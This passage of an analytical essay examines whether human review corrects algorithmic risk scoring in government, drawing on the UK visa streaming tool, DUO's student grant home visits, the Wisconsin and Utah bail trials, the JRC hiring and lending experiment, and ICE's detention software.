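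According to JCWI's barristers in Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020), people with "suspect" nationalities got higher risk scores, and officials then examined their applications intensively and more sceptically, and took longer to decide. This is compatible with the Home Office's defence, because the tool could have refused nobody and still caused some applicants to face a much harder examination than others.

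Every visa application reached a person who could grant or refuse it, unlike the missed overpayments in the invented example, but the tool affected how much scrutiny each one got. This was a constraint on officials if managers required longer checks on red cases, or deference if the red label itself made officials suspicious. The barristers' account fits both explanations, and telling them apart would take an experiment, such as giving some applications a random rating.

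Still We Rise's *We won! Home Office to stop using racist visa algorithm* (2020) quotes a statement in which Foxglove's director, Cori Crider, blamed "racist feedback loops". Such a loop could work as in the example of the two nationalities, where extra scrutiny produces refusals that then count as evidence of risk. Outsiders cannot check whether this happened. Palmiotto reports that the algorithm's full details remain unknown, and according to Computer Weekly, the Home Office admitted having a list of riskier countries but did not publish it.

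No court ruled on any of this. Euronews' *UK to stop using racist visa algorithm after legal challenge* (2020) reported the Home Office's announcement that it would stop using the tool from 7 August 2020. Civil Service World's *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge* reported that the Home Office's lawyers promised to consider the use of nationality in a redesign, but wrote that this did not mean accepting the allegations. The case is good evidence of how an agency can set how much scrutiny an application gets before anyone decides it, but weaker evidence of how many refusals the ratings caused, because the account of their effects comes from the claimants' side.

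The Home Office kept sorting applications, using an "interim workflow routing solution" that it introduced in 2020 and still used for visit visas at the time of ICIBI's *An inspection of visit visa operations December 2022 to January 2023*. The visa service had just over 1,400 staff and processed 1.29 million visit visa applications in the first nine months of 2022, according to EIN. That is about 920 for each member of staff, including those who decide no applications. With that workload, the service probably could not give every application the same attention, and probably had little reason to.

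### Five complications with Article 22

The Home Office's distinction between allocating and deciding also matters for Article 22 of the GDPR. In *Is That Your Final Decision?*, Binns and Veale set out five complications for processes with several stages.

**Some people may get no human input even if the process as a whole has plenty.** Officials are heavily involved in ETIAS, but a traveller without a hit gets an authorisation that no person has considered. The parallel EU directive for law enforcement restricts decisions with an "adverse" legal effect, while Article 22 of the GDPR omits that word. Palmiotto reports that Veale and Binns infer from this that the GDPR covers favourable decisions too.

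**It can be unclear which step counts as the decision.** SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, produced risk reports on individuals. People who challenged it in court argued that submitting such a report was already a decision about the person. The court agreed that submitting a report affected people significantly, but didn't say whether it met the full definition in Article 22, according to *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025). The EU's Court of Justice later held in SCHUFA, a ruling Adams-Prassl quotes, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

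**A "significant" effect could mean a possible effect or an actual one.** Suppose the software rates a visa applicant green and the applicant soon gets a visa. The software did this person no harm, but it could have rated them red. If possible effects count, Article 22 protects everyone the software rates. If only actual effects count, it protects only some applicants, and the agency can't know which ones until the process is over.

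**An automated stage can rule out results before a person gets involved.** Suppose an employer's software ranks 500 job applicants and a manager interviews the top 20. The manager may choose carefully and freely among the 20, but cannot hire any of the other 480.

**Focusing on the final decision can distract from the earlier steps.** Hildebrandt's review for Jotwell gives the example of software that estimates how much a customer is willing to pay. If an employee uses the estimate to decide on someone's insurance or housing, Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply, because a human makes the final decision. She calls this perhaps the most significant of five complications. The GDPR's general rules on transparency and on having a legal basis still apply to the earlier steps wherever the software processes personal data.

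Davis and Schwemer (2023), in *Rethinking Decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR*, would address several of these problems by reading "decision" broadly enough to include a recommendation or ranking that leads to a particular result for someone. They note that a recital of the GDPR says a decision "may include a measure", and they find it absurd that involving a human with no real influence on the outcome could be enough to avoid the rule. On their reading, a red rating might count as a decision separate from the official's refusal.

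Davis and Schwemer also give the main objection to their proposal, which is that the word "solely" in Article 22 seems to add nothing if every automated step before a human decision can itself be a decision. Courts normally assume that legislators meant each word to have an effect. Binns and Veale expect that courts and regulators will struggle to settle on interpretations that are clear, fair and consistent across many realistic cases.

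## How have risk scores chosen whom welfare fraud investigators examine?

The visa tool's critics could not show how much of the unequal treatment came from its ratings and how much from the officials who read them. In a Dutch student grant scheme, the two effects can be separated because the figures show students' origins before and after each step.

DUO, the Dutch student finance agency, gives students who live away from their parents about €200 a month more than those who live at home, according to DutchNews.nl (2024), so a student can gain by registering at another address while still living at home. From 2012 to 2023, DUO gave every recipient the risk score described earlier, based on type of education, age and distance from the parents' home. Its staff then chose whom to visit. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* puts the number of students scored at more than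 350,000. In 2024 the government announced €61 million in compensation and apologised for indirect discrimination, in which a neutral-looking rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification.

### From a score to a home visit

DUO asked Algorithm Audit, a foundation that tests algorithms for bias, to examine the process. Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* ("Preventing bias", 2024) traces the score to a pilot in the Twente region around 2009. DUO's predecessor proposed signs of misuse, local fraud investigators tried them out, and the two refined the list together. They based the criteria on experience, common sense and patterns they noticed while reading lists of students. In 2010, DUO calculated the weights from data on 934 students, but it left no record of its reasoning or of how it had assembled the comparison group. If investigators had already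 been looking mainly at certain kinds of student, the weights would have reproduced that focus.

Scores ran from 0 to 180. DUO sorted them into five categories from very high to very low, with a sixth for students whose distance from their parents it could not calculate. An employee received a list of students for a region, which showed each student's score alongside their name, sex, date of birth, address, course and parents' addresses. The employee worked down the list, in principle from the highest score, but no category led automatically to a visit, and the employee could pass over high-scoring students or pick lower-scoring ones.

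DUO required employees to leave out couples, single parents and residents of student houses, among others, and to look for students registered near their parents, at a crowded address or with unrelated elderly people. A young student living with relatives could also move up the list. Outside agencies made the visits, and the number of students selected depended on how many visits DUO had agreed with the agencies in each region. The agencies' capacity, more than any chosen cutoff score, therefore determined how far down the list the visits went.

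In 2014, the two highest categories contained 42,800 of the 248,650 recipients. Staff selected about 2,400 students from these two categories, or 6%, and another 780 from the other categories. A student in the top two categories was about 15 times as likely to be selected as one in the three lowest. DUO's employees had much more freedom than the DWP employee who decides on an advance, since they could select students from lower categories and pass over most of those in the top two.

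### How much of the disparity came from the score

Statistics Netherlands later supplied figures on students' origins. Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) uses them to compare students of Dutch origin with students who have a non-European migration background, meaning they or a parent were born outside Europe. The figures cover everyone who received the grant on a particular date, so they have no sampling error.

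In 2014, students with a non-European background were 2.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to fall into the top two risk categories. The formula did not include origin, but it raised the scores of vocational students, and 63% of students at the lowest vocational levels had a non-European background, compared with 13% at universities. Students with a non-European background also lived close to their parents more often, which raised their scores further. They were older on average, which lowered their scores, but not enough to cancel the other two effects.

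After staff had made their selection, students with a non-European background were 6.2 times as likely to be selected as students of Dutch origin. This ratio includes the effect of the score, so it doesn't show what the staff added. Comparing students within the same risk group is a better guide. The ratio was 5.5 among students rated high or very high risk and 1.8 among those in the three lower categories.

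Another way to separate the two steps is to calculate what would have happened if staff had picked students at random, taking as many from each risk group as they actually did. Algorithm Audit's figures for each group are detailed enough to do this.

| Share with a non-European background | 2014 | 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All recipients | 22% | 39% |
| Students rated high or very high | 36% | 38% |
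| Selected students, if staff had picked at random within each risk group | 32% | 38% |
| Students whom staff actually selected | 63% | 68% |

In 2014 the score alone would have raised the share of students with a non-European background from 22% to 32%. The manual step raised it to 63%. The 32% estimate slightly understates the score's effect, because staff started at the top of the list, where these students were most common. Even if every student picked from the top two categories had instead been picked at random from the highest one, the share would have reached only about 38%.

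The manual step appears to have added even more disparity in 2019. By then, a change in the law had limited new grants to vocational students. Students with a non-European background were 0.9 times as likely as those of Dutch origin to get a high rating, but 3.6 times as likely to be selected.

However, the 0.9 makes the score look fairer than it was, because it averages students who escaped attention due to missing data with others, mostly children of immigrants, who attracted more of it. DUO often had no address for the parents of refugees and other immigrants, so many of these students fell into the "unknown" category, which staff rarely checked. Among students outside that category, those with a non-European background were about 1.4 times as likely as the rest to get a high rating.

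The minister responsible, Robbert Dijkgraaf, wrote to parliament that the bias was "even more pronounced than we thought" (quoted in Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought*, 2024). When members of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, asked him about the finding that manual selection had strengthened the bias, he replied that he recognised this from an earlier investigation by the accountants PwC and regretted it.

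### Why manual selection widened the gap

DUO's employees had wide discretion and used it, and most of the disparity appeared at their step. This seems to contradict the claim that control lies with whoever designs the score. But the employees were also following instructions written before they considered any student. An instruction to look for certain living arrangements is as much an upstream choice as a threshold is.

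Algorithm Audit's first report gives good evidence that the instructions affected who was selected. In 2014, students living between 1 metre and 1 kilometre from their parents had an average score 3.0 times that of all students, but were 6.8 times as likely to be selected for a visit. For students at a different address in the same postcode area as their parents, the figures were 3.7 and 8.3. The score already counted a short distance from their parents against these students, and the instructions told staff to count it again. Algorithm Audit recommends against using the same criterion at two stages.

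Distance alone can't explain the whole gap. About 42% to 44% of the students living between 1 metre and 1 kilometre from their parents had a non-European background. If staff had picked students at random from only that group, the share among those picked would have been well below the actual 63%.

Other instructions probably contributed. DUO had stopped checking student houses because it found little misuse when it investigated 366 residents in Groningen in 2013, and because such visits were difficult both practically and legally. If students of Dutch origin were more likely to live in these houses, excluding them shifted visits towards other students. Focusing on students who lived with relatives could have had a similar effect. DutchNews.nl points out that a student who lives with a brother or an aunt is legally entitled to the larger grant.

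Some employees may also have reacted to foreign-sounding names, which were on the list. Algorithm Audit found no indication that prejudice among individual officials caused the disparity, but its addendum did not set out to explain the disparity. The first report describes the selection process as opaque and the employees' actual working methods as hard to determine. The lack of any sign of prejudice is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

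DUO could have tested whether names affected selections by giving two employees the same list, with names on only one copy. If their selections had matched, the instructions would be the more likely cause. The foundation suggests hiding names and other irrelevant details in future, which would remove one possible cause even if nobody measures its effect.

### What random checks showed

DUO responded to criticism of its methods by saying that they worked. Together with government auditors, it checked random samples of students in 2014 and 2017 and found misuse in 3.6% and 3.8% of cases. Checks on students chosen using the risk score and manual selection found misuse in 38.9% of cases in 2014 and 35.3% in 2019. Algorithm Audit accepts this as evidence that the process was effective, in the sense that it found misuse about ten times as often as random checks did.

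However, the comparison measures the score and the manual selection together. The researchers could use the random samples to examine the score alone, because they could see which category each sampled student fell into.

| Risk category in the random sample | Misuse found, 2014 | Misuse found, 2017 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High or very high | 7 of 49 (14.3%) | 2 of 111 (1.8%) |
| All others, including unknown | 7 of 338 (2.1%) | 9 of 182 (4.9%) |

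In 2014, misuse was more common among high-scoring students than among the rest. But the rate among high-scoring students, 7 of 49, was far below the 38.9% that the full process achieved, even allowing for the small sample, which means the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 7% and 27%. In 2017, when the sample contained only vocational students, misuse was no more common among high-scoring students than among the rest. It appeared rarer, but 11 cases in all are too few to be sure.

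The two samples also differ on distance, the criterion with the best support. In 2014, 5 of the 21 sampled students living between 1 metre and 1 kilometre from their parents were misusing the grant, compared with none of the 137 living more than 50 kilometres away. In 2017, none of the 24 students in the nearer group were misusing it. When Algorithm Audit reanalysed only the vocational students in the 2014 sample, it found no significant differences there either. Distance seems to have helped predict misuse among students at universities and colleges of higher education, most of whom stopped receiving the grant after the law changed in 2015. DUO considered adjusting the score then but left it unchanged.

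By 2019 the score may have been useless for the students it was applied to, yet more than a third of checks still found misuse. The most likely explanation is that staff, guided by their instructions, were picking out suspicious living arrangements with some success. Supporters of human review could fairly cite this, but the same step also produced most of the disparity.

Someone defending DUO could argue that staff were, if anything, too ready to visit students of Dutch origin, since so many of those visits found no misuse. Among students visited in 2014 whose outcome is known, DUO judged that about 60% of those with a non-European background were misusing the grant, compared with about 17% of all others. Both percentages follow from Algorithm Audit's figures. The gap was smaller in 2019, at roughly 51% and 32%.

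The addendum attributes the large number of findings against students with a non-European background mostly to excessive checking. Excessive checking explains the number of findings but not the higher rate per visit, because checking a group more often doesn't by itself make each check more likely to find misuse. Misuse may have been more common in this group, or the instructions may have led staff to the clearest cases in this group and to doubtful ones in the other. Investigators may also have read the same evidence differently depending on who lived there, but the researchers could not examine this.

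A random sample could help decide between these, but the existing ones are too small. If misuse were twice as common among students with a non-European background, at 6% against 3%, a random sample would need roughly 2,500 students to show the difference reliably. That is not far below the 3,179 DUO selected for checks in all of 2014. Even a sample of that size would not show whether investigators judged the two groups by the same standard.

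### Eleven years without a change

Unlike many of the upstream choices described so far, DUO's criteria were not hidden from the public. Letters to parliament and court judgments had mentioned them since 2012, but Algorithm Audit found no sign that members of parliament, the ministry, government auditors, journalists or lawyers had warned DUO at the time that the criteria might affect some groups more than others. This resembles Debnam's point about issues that stay off the agenda without anyone suppressing them.

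DUO reported on the effectiveness of its process every year, underwent privacy audits and commissioned the random samples, mainly to estimate how much money it was losing. None of this measured the effect on different groups. The minister told the Tweede Kamer that there was no data protection impact assessment when the scoring began because the requirement arrived only in 2018. After the childcare benefits scandal, DUO checked whether the score discriminated directly and concluded, correctly, that it didn't use origin. DUO seems not to have considered indirect discrimination.

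Lawyers finally drew attention to the problem when they told journalists that 367 of the 376 students they had represented in these cases had a migration background. DUO stopped using the score in June 2023.

Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) says the system discriminates against racialised groups and vocational students. The minister had already conceded part of the second point, telling the Tweede Kamer that the statistical link between type of education and misuse had been too weak to justify using education as a criterion. An official reviewing one student's file could not easily have discovered this, because testing whether a criterion predicts misuse requires a sample of many students.

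### The reply that a person always decides

Agencies often answer criticism of their scores by pointing out that software does not decide anyone's case. DWP calls human intervention its ultimate safeguard on Universal Credit advances. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*, which summarises a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, also describes a process with no automated decision-making.

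The reply was also true of DUO, where an employee selected every student, an outside investigator went to the address, and DUO then decided whether the student had broken the rules. But the reply works as a defence only if people remove the errors and unequal treatment that come from the score. At DUO, the disparity was about three times as large after the first human step as before it.

The reply also overlooks the harm that an investigation can cause regardless of the final decision. A student visited by an investigator has to account for where they sleep, whatever the investigator then reports. In 2014, 1,570 of the 2,810 completed checks found nothing wrong. Those cases ended with the right decision, so a count of wrongful findings would include none of them. Students with a non-European background were 3.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to undergo one of these needless checks.

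Investigators also could not detect misuse by students they were never sent to visit. If the 3.6% in the 2014 random sample was accurate, roughly 9,000 recipients were misusing the grant. DUO's checks found 1,240 of them, or about one in seven, though the sample was small and the true share could be as low as one in twelve or as high as almost one in four. The addendum notes that DUO checked students of Dutch origin less and so detected their misuse less often. Visiting agents could not have corrected this difference even if they had judged every address perfectly.

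A fair reviewer can do little about a skewed set of cases. In the last human step, students could object to a finding of misuse. DUO upheld objections equally often whatever the student's origin, and the addendum found no bias in this procedure. But in the four years for which Algorithm Audit had figures, between 79% and 85% of the students who objected had a non-European background.

DWP has avoided some of DUO's weaknesses by hiding the score from its employees and mixing in a random control group. It also checks for unequal treatment, which DUO never did. UKAuthority reports that DWP runs a weekly fairness analysis because of some evidence of bias towards older claimants. It also reports pilots of similar models for other parts of Universal Credit, including self-employment, housing, savings and people who live together.

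If the model wrongly flags older people more often, they will wait more often for money they need to pay bills, even if the employee approves every honest request. DWP's published assessment might not reveal this because, like DUO's figures on effectiveness, it relies on what staff concluded about the cases they saw. Refusal rates by age in the control group would be more informative, because they would show whether older claimants chosen at random are also refused more often.

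The Dutch childcare benefits scandal did far more damage than DUO's home visits. The tax authority wrongly accused more than 20,000 families of fraud, and officials demanded very large repayments that often left parents in financial difficulty. Published accounts differ on how much of the damage to attribute to software. Recanati (2024), in *Automated Decision-Making in Government and the Risk to Democratic Norms*, attributes the accusations to an algorithm introduced in 2012. *KI unter Aufsicht*, from the Berlin research institute HIIG, attributes the discriminatory results to the system combined with how people handled the cases. TU/e's *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026) adds that the authority's approach to fraud harmed parents of non-Dutch origin more.

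HIIG's description is more useful for judging human review, because it means that people handled these cases and the results were still discriminatory. But none of the three accounts gives the parents' origins before and after each step, the kind of figures available for DUO. The scandal therefore shows that human involvement did not prevent serious harm, but not whether officials deferred to the system, followed harsh rules they had no power to change, or added prejudice of their own.

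DUO could not have produced those figures from its own files, because it held no data on students' migration background. An employee in one region saw a list of names and addresses, and could not have known how uneven the visits were nationally. Dijkgraaf told the Tweede Kamer in 2024 that some groups had faced a disproportionate chance of a home visit, and that investigators had reached this conclusion without looking at individual cases.

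## Does a displayed recommendation change what reviewers decide?

DUO's employees could see each student's risk score, but nobody tested whether they would have chosen differently without it. Researchers have tested this in American courts, on decisions about real arrestees.

### The Dane County trial

After an arrest in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judicial officer called a commissioner sets the terms of the person's release before trial. The commissioner can accept a signature bond, which is only a promise to return to court, or require cash bail, which the person must deposit before going free. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the commissioner received a printout from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in a randomly chosen half of cases.

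The PSA uses a defendant's age and criminal history to score the risk of missing a court date and the risk of committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6. It also flags a raised risk of violent crime. A local formula then combines these scores with the county's policies and resources to recommend either a signature bond or cash bail. The county had therefore decided in advance how much risk would lead to a cash bail recommendation, though the commissioner was free to ignore the recommendation.

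Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analysed 1,891 cases from the first year. The commissioner gave signature bonds in 705 of the 943 cases without the printout and in 705 of the 948 cases with it. They concluded that the PSA had little overall effect, but saw tentative signs that it made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men it rated as risky.

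Those totals make it look as though the commissioner ignored the printout. However, court staff calculated the PSA for every case, including those where the commissioner never saw it, so researchers can compare each decision with its recommendation. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, published the counts behind these percentages:

| What the system recommended | Cash bail imposed, printout hidden | Cash bail imposed, printout shown |
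| --- | --- | --- |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| All cases | 238 of 943 (25%) | 243 of 948 (26%) |

Seeing the printout moved decisions towards the recommendation, whether it was for or against cash bail, and these opposite shifts almost cancelled out. Agreement with the recommendation rose by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), which is unlikely to be due to chance. Even so, the commissioner rejected almost half of the cash bail recommendations they saw.

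The trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), also found modest but statistically significant shifts towards the recommendations. For example, people who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime received signature bonds in 45% of cases with the printout and 58% without it. Cash bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference.

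These shifts had no measurable effect on later outcomes. People committed new crimes in 28% of cases with the printout and 27% without it, and the trial found no significant difference in missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. Griffin and colleagues tentatively suggest that this was because the scores were poor at separating risky people from safe ones, and because bail seemed to change the behaviour of only about 5% of arrestees.

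Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the commissioner made mistakes equally often with and without the printout, and that always following the PSA would have been worse because it would have led to more unnecessary cash bail. It was probably good, then, that the commissioner rejected so many recommendations.

There are two reasons for caution about the size of the effect. Harvard Gazette (2024) describes the decisions in the interim data as those of a single judge, so they may reflect one person's habits. The same judge also decided cases with and without the printout. If seeing the printouts led the judge to weigh criminal history differently in cases without them too, the trial would understate the PSA's influence. Ben-Michael and colleagues assume no such carry-over. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate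 how a trial's design choices can change the effect it measures.

### The same score in Utah

A second trial of the PSA took place in four Utah counties, where judges decided from paper files without a hearing. They saw the charges, a police officer's sworn account of the arrest and any criminal record they chose to look up. In a random half of cases they also saw the PSA. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports the decisions in 9,855 cases.

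In Dane County the system was harsher than the commissioner, but in Utah the judges were much harsher than the system. When the Utah system recommended release without cash bail, judges agreed in about 20% of cases if they couldn't see the recommendation and about 28% if they could (calculated from the counts in the paper). With so many cases, this difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. When the system did not recommend release, seeing the recommendation made almost no difference.

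The same instrument made judges more lenient in one place, while in the other it made decisions harsher for some people and milder for others. Whether Utah's shift was an improvement depends on a value judgement. In *Triage Score*, the case for showing judges the PSA generally gets stronger as the assumed harm of imposing cash bail rises.

A release recommendation shifted the Utah judges' decisions by about 8 points, and a cash bail recommendation shifted the Dane County commissioner's by about 8 points. The Utah judges heard from no lawyers, which might be expected to make them rely more on the score, but the two places differ in too many ways for this comparison to settle whether hearings matter. The Utah judges still rejected 72% of the release recommendations they saw, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that reviewers approve whatever they are shown.

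### When contradicting the system costs more

A judge might follow a recommendation because it contains useful information, or because a mistake would be worse after contradicting it. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) presents a model that separates these two reasons.

Suppose a judge must detain or release a defendant. Let D be the cost of detaining someone who would have behaved well, and R the cost of releasing someone who then commits a crime or misses court. Without a recommendation, the judge follows the earlier cost rule for thresholds and detains if the probability of a bad outcome is above D / (D + R).

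Now suppose the system recommends detention. If the judge releases the defendant anyway and it goes badly, the judge suffers an extra cost, x, such as public criticism or an audit. The rule becomes:

detain if the probability of a bad outcome > D / (D + R + x)

A recommendation to release can have the opposite effect, by adding a cost, y, to a needless detention. The threshold is then (D + y) / (D + R + y). With D at 40, R at 60, x at 60 and y at 20, the judge applies three different standards:

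| What the judge sees | Probability above which the judge detains |
| --- | --- |
| No recommendation | 40 / 100 = 40% |
| Recommendation to detain | 40 / 160 = 25% |
| Recommendation to release | 60 / 120 = 50% |

Suppose a judge considers everything, including the system's score, and puts a defendant's risk at 30%. The judge releases the defendant if the screen shows only the score, but detains them if it also shows a recommendation to detain. The judge's estimate of the risk is the same in both cases, so better training in statistics would not help, but changing who takes the blame for a bad release might.

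McLaughlin and Spiess give two reasons why reviewers might try harder to avoid mistakes that come from departing from a recommendation. One is institutional, since such a mistake could bring an audit or criticism. The other is loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. If people treat the recommended action as their starting point, a mistake they make by departing from it feels like a loss. McLaughlin and Spiess add that a high score can work as an implied recommendation, so removing the word "detain" from the screen may not remove the effect.

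Following advice too readily can still be better than having no advice. In McLaughlin and Spiess's simplest example, the judge and the software each see a different random number between 0 and 1, and the defendant behaves badly if the two add up to at least 1. The software recommends detention when its number is above 0.5. If a wrongful detention counts as a loss of 40 and a wrongful release as a loss of 60, a judge deciding alone has an average loss of 12 per case. Advice cuts that to 6. If the judge also fears contradicting a recommendation to detain, and so counts a wrongful release against that advice as an extra 60, the average loss rises only to about 6.3, not including the extra 60.

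Advice works so well here because the software has useful information that the judge lacks. Without it, recommendations could only push the judge towards the wrong threshold. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings any recommendation is worse than none. They suggest issuing less often the recommendation that people are afraid to contradict, and giving no advice in borderline cases. Both choices would be made before a person reviews the case.

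The model is theoretical, and the court trials can't test it directly because they showed the scores and the recommendation together. McLaughlin and Spiess cite two empirical studies that bear on it. Albright (2023) isolated the effect of recommendations on bail decisions and found that the recommendations changed how judges weighed risks. In a laboratory experiment, Green and Chen (2021) found that showing people a risk assessment could make them too sensitive to risk, at the expense of other things that make a decision good. In Simon's terms, the display may supply a value premise as well as a factual one.

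### Hiring and lending with a discriminatory system

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to.

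The applicants were real people who had done a task beforehand. In the hiring version, they had added up numbers for five minutes. In the lending version, they had received a loan, which tripled in value, and decided how much to pay back. The professionals earned money according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

The researchers randomly assigned the professionals to three groups. One group of 460 decided alone. Another 474 saw recommendations from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 saw recommendations from a "generic" system that used both. The generic system strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. The researchers told its users that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed a grade for each characteristic, so a user could see that an applicant had lost marks for being a woman.

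Participants followed the generic system as often as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent it from producing discriminatory results. They had an explicit warning and could see the problem on the screen, so the result is discouraging for the AI Act's approach of making overseers aware of a system's limits.

The fair and generic systems may have had equal influence because both had little, so the result doesn't show that the professionals followed either one blindly. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". The generic system predicted performance somewhat better, with about 91% accuracy in hiring against 85% for the fair one. The researchers did not check either figure on a separate set of applicants. Since the professionals' pay depended on the applicant's performance, some may have followed the generic system to earn more. In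 later interviews and workshops with 13 participants, people said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness if the two conflicted.

The fair system reduced gender bias but not bias by nationality. Germans tended to prefer German applicants and Italians preferred Italians, and Gaudeul and colleagues say that participants overrode the fair system's suggestions to suit such preferences. Following advice mainly when it fits one's existing beliefs is called selective adherence, a term in the title of Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's 2022 article on public sector decisions (cited in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023). This matters for human review because a reviewer with real independence can use it to restore a bias that the designers had removed.

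This experiment offers mixed evidence that advice gives people cover to act on their prejudices. If it did, their stated preferences should have predicted their choices better when they had a system's advice, but Gaudeul and colleagues found that preferences mattered equally with and without it. The professionals seem to have brought their biases with them, and the fair system removed only some of them.

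### Timing, explanations and reflection

An agency that wants independent reviewers could ask for their judgement before showing them the recommendation. This would at least reveal how often the advice changes a decision. The Wisconsin, Utah and Joint Research Centre experiments all showed the advice first, so we can't learn from them whether the order matters. McLaughlin and Spiess's model gives a reason to doubt that changing the order would be enough. A judge who leans towards release, then sees a recommendation to detain, still faces the extra downside of contradicting it when making the final decision.

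Explanations are another common proposal. Both systems in the hiring and lending experiment explained their recommendations, so the results don't isolate the effect of explanations, but they show that an explanation can reveal discrimination without making people less likely to follow the advice. An analysis from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI may help explain this. According to the psychologist Nicolas Spatola's summary in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), explanations reduce over-reliance only if checking them is easier than doing the task unaided and people have a good reason to check.

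Spatola reports that in his own experiments, people relied more over time on a system that gave direct answers instead of helping them think, and became worse at noticing even obvious errors when it later gave wrong answers. A short trial could therefore make review look safer than it is, because participants would have had little time to come to rely on the system. Spatola's article gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it doesn't establish how large this problem is. Someone could look for it in Dane County by checking whether the commissioner agreed with the printout more often towards the end of the 30 months.

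*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also says that people's first experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later. As a possible remedy, it discusses getting users to think slowly and deliberately. An agency could do this by requiring a written reason before each decision, so that overrides aren't the only decisions that take extra work.

### Why the results differ

Automation bias includes both missing problems that the system did not flag and acting on its wrong advice. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. Experiments can find either tendency, depending on the participants and the task.

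Expertise seems to help people resist incorrect advice more than it helps them accept correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The public followed incorrect advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, but the cadets were no better at accepting correct advice. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. That comparison depends partly on how often the advice was right, since people can reject correct advice only when they get some. Cadets differ from the public in more than training, so the gap may have other causes.

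*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) reviews earlier research and reports that complex tasks and time pressure can increase over-reliance, while having to answer to other people reduces it. This might explain why judges, whose decisions are public, rejected so many recommendations. But accountability could also increase over-reliance. If the public blames a judge more for a bad release when the system had advised against it, then answering to the public raises x in McLaughlin and Spiess's model. An agency would need to know what its reviewers expect to be blamed for.

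The quality of the advice also affects how to read a weak result. In Dane County, people with quite different scores missed court at similar rates, so a commissioner had good reason to give the printout little weight. Reviewers might follow a more accurate system much more often, and that would not be evidence of bias.

Laboratory studies usually give reviewers little information that the system lacks. In the hiring and lending experiment, people and software worked from the same list of characteristics, except that the fair system ignored two of them. A commissioner in Dane County could read the police account and sometimes learned about the person's job and family from a defence lawyer. One reason to require human review is that people may have such extra information, so experiments that leave it out may underrate human review.

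Green concluded in his survey of oversight policies that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot reliably oversee algorithms. The Dane County results are an exception on accuracy, because the commissioner made better decisions than following the PSA alone would have produced. The effects on decisions were fairly consistent across the two court trials. Showing the recommendation changed the decision in roughly 8 out of 100 cases where it disagreed with the reviewer's usual leaning, and more among some high-scoring groups. Such a change could mean that a defendant had to pay bail.

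## What happens when the default changes but the reviewer's powers do not?

The court trials changed what judges saw in some cases but not in others. An agency can also change the recommendation in every case at once, without changing its officials' legal powers. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) did this on 5 June 2017, when it removed "release" from the recommendations its detention software could make.

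### ICE's Risk Classification Assessment

When ICE arrests someone it wants to deport, an officer must decide whether to detain that person while the case continues. The law makes detention mandatory for some people. ICE may detain the others or release them, either on a bond of at least $1,500 or on conditions without a bond. ICE accepts that officers must judge each of these cases individually.

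Since 2013, officers have made this decision with software called the Risk Classification Assessment. It combines database records with answers from an interview, rates the person's danger to the public and risk of absconding as low, medium or high, and turns the two ratings into a recommendation. At first it could recommend release, detention with a bond, detention without one, or leaving the matter to a supervisor. According to *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020), the officer records whether they agree and must give reasons for any disagreement. A supervisor then makes the final decision.

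ICE removed the bond recommendation in February 2015 and the release recommendation in June 2017. The Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, justified the second change by citing an executive order against "catch and release", according to the ABA Journal. Officers could still propose release and supervisors could still order it. But after the second change, officers had to explain releasing someone the software rated as low risk on both counts, whereas previously they had to explain detaining that person.

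Two detainees sued ICE's New York office in 2020, claiming that it had secretly stopped releasing people. Their expert compared decisions from January 2013 to 5 June 2017 with decisions from then until September 2019. In the first period, the office released about 16% of people and set a bond for another 13%. In the second, it released under 2% and set four bonds in more than two years. Among people the software rated as low risk on both counts, the share released or given a bond fell from 47% to 4%.

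ICE denied having such a policy and said the software left decisions "squarely in the hands of ICE personnel". In *Velesaca v. Decker* (2020), federal judge Hellerstein found that the plaintiffs could probably prove the policy existed, and ordered the office to stop applying it while the case continued.

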